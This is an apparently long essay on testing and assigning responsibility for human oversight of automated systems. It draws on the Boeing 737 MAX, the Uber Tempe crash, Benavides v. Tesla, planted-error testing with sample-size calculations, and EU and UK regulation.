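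The FAA then told pilots about the failure and instructed them to leave the power to the motor off for the rest of the flight. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had apparently cut the power, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Data from the last half-minute suggest that the power was back on when MCAS pushed the nose down again.

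In the NRC's terms, the first crew had shown that a successful response was feasible, but such a response clearly wasn't reliable. The NTSB found that the responses on all three flights differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. It left it to the national authorities investigating the accidents to judge whether the pilots had acted well.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that Boeing and other manufacturers should consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It should also develop standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first, and then require such systems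 in airliners. The FAA's main guidance on these safety assessments dated from 1988, and the FAA and industry had already reported in a joint study in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error weren't very satisfactory.

A more realistic simulation might not have led Boeing to change the design, but it would at least have exposed pilots to the competing alerts. Someone testing AI oversight could easily make the same mistake. For example, if a faulty update makes benefits software misread hundreds of claims, the reviewer will face a growing queue and angry phone calls as well as wrong recommendations. A test in which she calmly examines one wrong recommendation would leave out much of what makes the real failure hard to handle.

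### What to measure when overseers supervise AI

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues is a good starting point for testing oversight of AI, because its criterion is how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The three aims of oversight from an earlier section are handover, error detection and synergy (the person and the system doing better together than either could alone). Each aim needs a different test, and an overseer who passes one can still fail another.

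| Measure | What the tester records | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of the system's errors that the overseer lets through | Error detection |
| Wrongful overrides | Share of correct outputs that she changes or stops | Error detection and synergy |
| Time to intervene | Time from the failure until the situation is safe, compared with the time budget | Handover |
| Results with and without the overseer | Total harm when the system works alone and when she supervises it | All three |

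To test handover, the tester makes the system fail while the overseer is doing her normal work, sometimes with an alarm and sometimes without. The tester should measure the time until the situation is safe, not until the overseer first touches the controls. To test synergy, the tester also needs to know how well people do the task without the system.

The most important test compares results with and without the overseer, and it needs to measure harm as well as count errors. In a hypothetical example, a system working alone makes 20 minor errors and two severe ones. If each minor error does one unit of harm and each severe error does 50, the total harm is 120. An overseer corrects 15 of the minor errors but misses both severe ones and introduces 10 new minor errors by changing correct decisions. The number of errors falls by almost a quarter, from 22 to 17, but the harm falls only from 120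 to 115.

The framework also helps explain why an overseer failed. She may have lacked the right information, or had it but not noticed or understood it. She may have lacked the skill, authority or willingness to act, or had no useful action available. A reviewer who never sees an applicant's original documents needs a screen that shows them, and retraining her won't help.

Some of these faults can be found on paper. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they described each person's role and found a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. It makes sense to look for such problems before running tests, as nuclear companies check a design before they test it with crews. But completing the template only helps people describe and examine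 oversight, and doesn't show that oversight reduces harm.

Oversight of the system's overall behaviour needs its own test. For example, a tester could alter a batch of results so that the software appears to reject more women than equally qualified men, and see whether the person who monitors the overall figures notices.

### Planted errors and how many a test needs

A reliable system makes too few errors for anyone to learn much by waiting for them. Airports have the same problem with X-ray screening, because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the machine displays a message that it was a test and removes the picture so she can check the real bag. It also alerts her if she misses the picture. Her employer learns how many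 planted threats she finds, and she gets feedback she would otherwise almost never receive.

An employer can do the same with AI by putting known errors into an overseer's normal work. Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, described in an earlier section, did this by planting a dangerous command. The planted errors must look like normal output, and the employer has to withdraw any that the overseer misses before they affect anyone.

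Suppose an overseer finds 59 of 59 planted errors. If her true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

That is less than 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 5%. In general, if she finds every error, the number needed to rule out a miss rate of m or higher is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

rounded up. The last column of the table shows how many ordinary cases would contain that many errors, on average, if the system were wrong once in 1,000 cases.

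| Miss rate to rule out | Planted errors needed, with none missed | Ordinary cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |

An overseer who properly reviews 76 cases a day, as in an earlier example, would take about three and a half years to review 59,000. Someone else would then have to check every case again to find the errors she missed.

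The formula also shows that a small test can prove little. If all 15 participants in a test use a medical device correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

A test that requires overseers to catch all 59 errors will fail many good ones. Someone with a true miss rate of 2% would pass only about 30% of the time. A test of 93 errors that allows one miss also rules out a miss rate of 5%, and gives that person a somewhat better chance of passing. The employer has to choose the number of errors and the pass mark in advance, because anyone who can retake the test indefinitely will eventually pass by luck.

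The 59 errors also have to be reasonably independent. Finding 59 copies of the same mistake shows only that she recognises that mistake. If 59 overseers each find one error, the result is evidence about the group's average, and one of them might still be very bad at the job.

Wrongful overrides can be harder to test for than misses. Suppose the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the overseer catches 95% of its errors. If a wrongful override is as bad as a missed error, she improves the results only if she wrongly changes fewer than about one in 1,050 correct outputs. To show this with 95% confidence, she would have to review about 3,150 correct outputs without wrongly changing any. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a wrongful override, about 160 are enough. A regulator therefore can't set a sensible pass mark without deciding how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other.

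### Problems with planted errors

Planting errors makes errors more common, which by itself raises the share that people catch. The invented overseer from earlier sections considers a miss and a wrongful override equally bad. With her best strategy, she catches about 7% of errors when 1 case in 1,000 is wrong, but 38% when planted errors raise that to 20 in 1,000. A test at the higher rate would therefore show a catch rate more than five times the one she achieves in her normal work.

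One answer is to plant errors permanently, as airports do, so that the test conditions are also the normal working conditions. The higher hit rate then becomes a benefit, but the overseer also becomes readier to override correct outputs. In this example, she catches about 0.3 more real errors in every 1,000 cases and wrongly overrides about 2.5 more correct outputs. Permanent planting would be worthwhile only if a missed error did roughly eight times as much harm as a wrongful override, even before counting the cost of the tests. A missed bomb easily meets that threshold, but a minor error in a document may not.

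If testers plant errors only occasionally, they can hide a few among many normal cases and treat the result as a best case. An overseer who fails this test will probably do no better when errors are rarer.

Overseers may also learn to recognise planted errors. A pasted image can have an unnatural edge, and colleagues may warn each other about a fictional applicant who keeps appearing. The employer can make this harder by planting real errors the system has made, changing them often, and having someone independent keep the list of them. It should also examine a random sample of normal cases to see whether overseers catch natural errors as often as planted ones. If the system is very reliable, the sample will contain few natural errors, so the employer will be able to detect only a large difference between the two rates.

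No test can include an error that nobody has thought of. Testers can find more errors to include by studying past failures and incident reports and by trying to break the system in new ways, but a good result applies only to the kinds of error tested. Testing is also difficult because, as Langer and colleagues point out, some requirements have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. Testers can still include clear cases, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, but these won't settle the disputed ones.

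The test takes little of an overseer's time. If a review takes 5.5 minutes, she can review 59 planted cases in less than a day. If 2% of her cases are planted, those 59 would be spread over about 3,000 cases, or eight weeks of her work. Creating realistic errors and confirming that they are errors takes more work, and someone may have to do it again after each update. Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance will be hardest on small businesses. Providers could spare their customers much of this work by building a shared set of test cases, which each customer would then run with its own staff and workload.

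### Proposed tests and the state of European standards

Some people have proposed compulsory tests. Before the EU adopted the AI Act, a researcher argued in an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine that assessments of high-risk systems should include randomised controlled trials of oversight. Such a trial could randomly assign cases to the system alone or to the system with an overseer, and compare the results. The researcher described an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

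The final Act doesn't require such trials. Ben Green's proposal that government agencies should produce evidence that their planned oversight works would have a similar effect without prescribing a method. It may be more practical, because a full trial for every system and every employer would be very expensive, and results from one office might not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by requiring a test when the result of a checklist isn't clear enough. But a clear result may still be wrong, so a regulator should probably always require tests where a missed error could kill someone.

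European standards could specify how to run these tests, but they aren't ready. In 2025 Langer and colleagues named two relevant drafts, a framework on trustworthy AI from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105. The European draft that covers human oversight was still in development in October 2026 (see the previous section). Laux and Ruschemeier want standards to refer to current research, which would help with choosing a test method. The harm from a missed error varies so much between systems that a single pass mark would make little sense. A standard could instead require companies to state what their overseers are supposed to catch, set and justify a pass mark before the test, report wrongful overrides as well as misses, and test again after major changes.

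Without something like this, companies can't know whether they comply, and regulators will find it hard to show violations. Langer and colleagues point out that a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

### When no person can do the job

A test may show that even trained overseers with good displays miss too many errors or act too late. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen in that case. An early European Parliament opinion, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, noted that having a person correct the system "is not feasible in all cases".

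The regulator should first require the company to change the job and repeat the test. People who fail with 15 seconds per case may succeed with five minutes, and people who miss a silent failure may respond well if an alarm sounds. Similarly, if the smallest proposed crew can't do its tasks, the NRC doesn't accept that staffing level, however well qualified the crew is.

If no reasonable change helps, the regulator should stop counting the overseer as a safeguard. The company would then have to show that the system is safe enough without her, for example because an automatic check blocks dangerous actions or the software handles only simple cases. The company could also delay decisions until someone has time to examine them, or make them easy to reverse. These changes need testing too, since an automatic check can miss errors.

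If the system still isn't safe enough, the regulator should refuse to allow that use. Similarly, the article in The Parliament Magazine concluded that nobody should introduce a biased system in its current form if oversight can't prevent the bias.

Refusing to approve a system can also do harm, because the alternative is often a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a diagnostic system makes three serious errors in 10,000 cases, whether or not doctors supervise it, and doctors working alone make five. A rule that prohibited every system without effective oversight would then cause two more serious errors per 10,000 cases. The regulator should therefore compare the unsupervised system with what people would use instead, and check that the patients who would do worse under the system aren't all from one group. If the system passes, the regulator can approve it openly as an automated system, with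 the safeguards it needs.

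## Who is blamed when supervision fails

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in if the car made a mistake. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a crime over the death, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

### The crash in Tempe

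The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" several times | Still looking down |
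| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labelled her an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when she took the wheel | Began to steer |

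The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Each time it relabeled Herzberg, it treated her as a new, seemingly stationary object. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its safety drivers routinely encountered them.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the driver could take over, but the software didn't alert her. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software didn't brake hard even to soften the impact.

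To stop in time, the car had to start braking fully about two seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before, so even an immediate alert would have come too late for a full stop. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. That margin is narrow, since the average take-over time in the pooled driving studies was 2.72 seconds. But Uber told its drivers to keep a foot above the brake, and even late braking might have given Herzberg time to get clear.

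Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British track test with a dummy supported it.

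### What Uber could have foreseen

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyers' claim that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. In both versions, she was looking at a phone when she should have been watching the road.

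Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed each driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

Uber encouraged drivers to report their own violations and those of colleagues. But drivers could lose their jobs for using a phone at the wheel, which gave them a good reason not to report themselves. Each driver was also alone in the car, so no colleague was there to notice a violation.

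| What went wrong | Did human-factors evidence make it foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| The driver stopped watching a system that usually worked | Yes, experiments had shown this since 1993 |
| She was looking at a phone | Partly: the evidence predicts divided attention, and Uber's own records showed phone use |
| The software relied on her to respond to an emergency in about a second, without an alert | Yes, people usually take longer to regain control |
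| Uber removed the second person | Partly: it gave one person more to do, but second monitors often help less than expected |
| Managers rarely checked whether drivers were watching | Yes, instructions alone do little to keep people checking |
| The software lost track of the pedestrian's path | No, this was an engineering problem, though Uber could have anticipated it |

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times in a self-driving car. But she started streaming before she reached the public road, so her attention didn't just drift during a dull drive. Participants in laboratory experiments usually neglect the automation because they have been assigned other tasks, whereas Vasquez apparently chose to do something the rules prohibited.

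The second person might also have helped more than the laboratory results suggest. A colleague in the next seat makes it harder for the driver to watch television, even though two people who monitor the same display may each leave the work to the other. The NTSB saw the second person partly as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He thought managers had become complacent too, because they removed the second person when the tests seemed to be going well.

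### One conviction

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide whether to bring charges. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

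Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor answered that she "had one job and one job only", to watch the road.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, but readers can easily mistake such a ranking for a verdict on who was most at fault.

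### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. People hold the operator responsible even though she had little control over what the system did, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

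Her argument starts from the mismatch between control and responsibility. Designers decide what the operator can see, and managers decide how many people work a shift and which repairs can wait. But when something fails, the operator's mistake is the most visible one. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) adds that US law makes pilots responsible for a flight even while software controls the aircraft.

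Elish applies this to Three Mile Island, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also not repaired a recurring fault in the filters. Yet in early headlines, the press blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to treating those actions as the whole explanation.

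Vasquez is a harder case for the argument. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with misleading information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road, working brakes and a simple instruction. She couldn't control how the software labelled a pedestrian, but she could have watched the road instead of a television show. Someone who is paid to monitor a system and chooses not to is at fault, even if many others would have done the same.

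But the driver's fault doesn't reduce Uber's, and neither can use the other's fault as an excuse. The nine drivers whom Uber retrained had broken the same phone ban, although their violations may have been less serious. It was partly luck that they were retrained and she was convicted, because no pedestrian crossed in front of their cars at the wrong moment. An employer with hundreds of drivers can expect that some will look away and that one will eventually do so when the software fails.

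Elish's concept therefore describes the criminal outcome fairly well, but not Vasquez's own conduct or every consequence for Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family, stopped testing for nine months and closed its Tempe operation.

### A shared verdict against Tesla

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver must constantly supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

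In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which raised Tesla's share of the total to almost three-quarters.

Tesla may pay less even if it loses its appeal. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla says that means three times its own share, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times all the compensation, which would leave the total at $243 million.

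In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). On appeal, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to reverse the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026.

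Juries don't explain their reasoning, and this verdict doesn't bind other courts. But the jury's division of blame fits the view that drivers can pay attention and are at fault when they don't, while manufacturers should expect some drivers to trust the automation too much. It is hard to stay attentive while supervising a reliable system for hours, though McGee could have chosen not to look for his phone.

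### The UK's user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relieves some drivers of the duty to watch. Regulators can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to intervene immediately. While the car drives itself, the person at the controls is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to regulators for the car's behaviour.

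The car can issue a transition demand, which gives the user a set time to take over. The user becomes responsible for the driving again when she takes control or the time runs out, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Victims can claim from the car's insurer under a separate 2018 law, and the insurer can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

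The Act assumes that people can't be relied on to watch a car that drives itself, but can respond to a clear request with enough notice. This fits the evidence much better than a duty of constant attention. The weak point is the handover, when the user may become legally responsible before she understands the traffic or can steer steadily.

The immunity wouldn't have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both were using systems that needed constant monitoring. The Act gives immunity only when a car needs no supervision, so people with the harder job of supervising a car are still subject to ordinary driving law.

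### Who should carry the duty

The case for putting the duty on the overseer is that she may be the last person who can prevent the harm, and only she can decide to put her phone away. If she knows that someone else will take the blame, she may be less careful. This concern is probably greater in an office than in a car, because someone who approves a wrong benefits decision doesn't risk injuring herself.

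Threats work better against choices than against lapses, though, because a driver can decide not to stream a show but can't decide never to let her mind wander. Even for choices, the evidence from Uber isn't encouraging, because at least 18 drivers used phones although they could be fired for it. They may have thought they were unlikely to be caught. The threat may still have had some effect, because we can't tell how many would have used phones without the rule. In the laboratory, telling people they were accountable helped some students but not professional pilots.

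Blame can also make supervision worse. Overseers who fear punishment may hesitate to override the system, or may hide near misses that would have revealed a weakness in it.

The employer can see patterns that no overseer can, such as 18 violations in less than a year, and it controls staffing, breaks and monitoring. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These measures were clearly possible, although Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop at 25 mph. However, constant filming is intrusive, and a private car owner has no employer to take such measures.

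Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety drivers are looking away in 10% of the moments when the car needs them, and that such cameras cut this to 2%. If making the employer liable leads it to install the cameras but also makes drivers less careful, the change is still worthwhile unless the lost care raises that 2% to more than 10%.

Designers can make a system depend less on its user's attention. Uber's engineers could have let the car brake in an emergency, as they did after the crash, and Boeing could have relied less on a quick response from pilots of the 737 MAX. One such change protects against every inattentive user, including those no employer supervises. The objection is that designers may hold back useful but imperfect systems if they have to pay whenever someone misuses them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposes making manufacturers liable for not adopting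 features that aren't standard in the industry in *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026), its web page on the appeal. But if meeting the industry standard were always enough to avoid liability, no manufacturer would have a legal reason to improve on it.

The law can divide blame among the overseer, the employer and the designer. It can treat a deliberate violation as the overseer's fault and still make the employer and the designer answer for lapses they could have predicted and reduced at reasonable cost. The overseer then still has a reason to be careful, and the others can't use her mistake as a complete defence.

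The EU AI Act goes some way towards this, because it places its duties on providers and deployers and doesn't fine individual overseers. But it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining a reviewer who missed an error after 15 seconds with a 30-page file. Before blaming her, an investigator should ask how many other reviewers would have missed the same error with the same workload. If most would have, dismissing her won't prevent similar errors from being missed.
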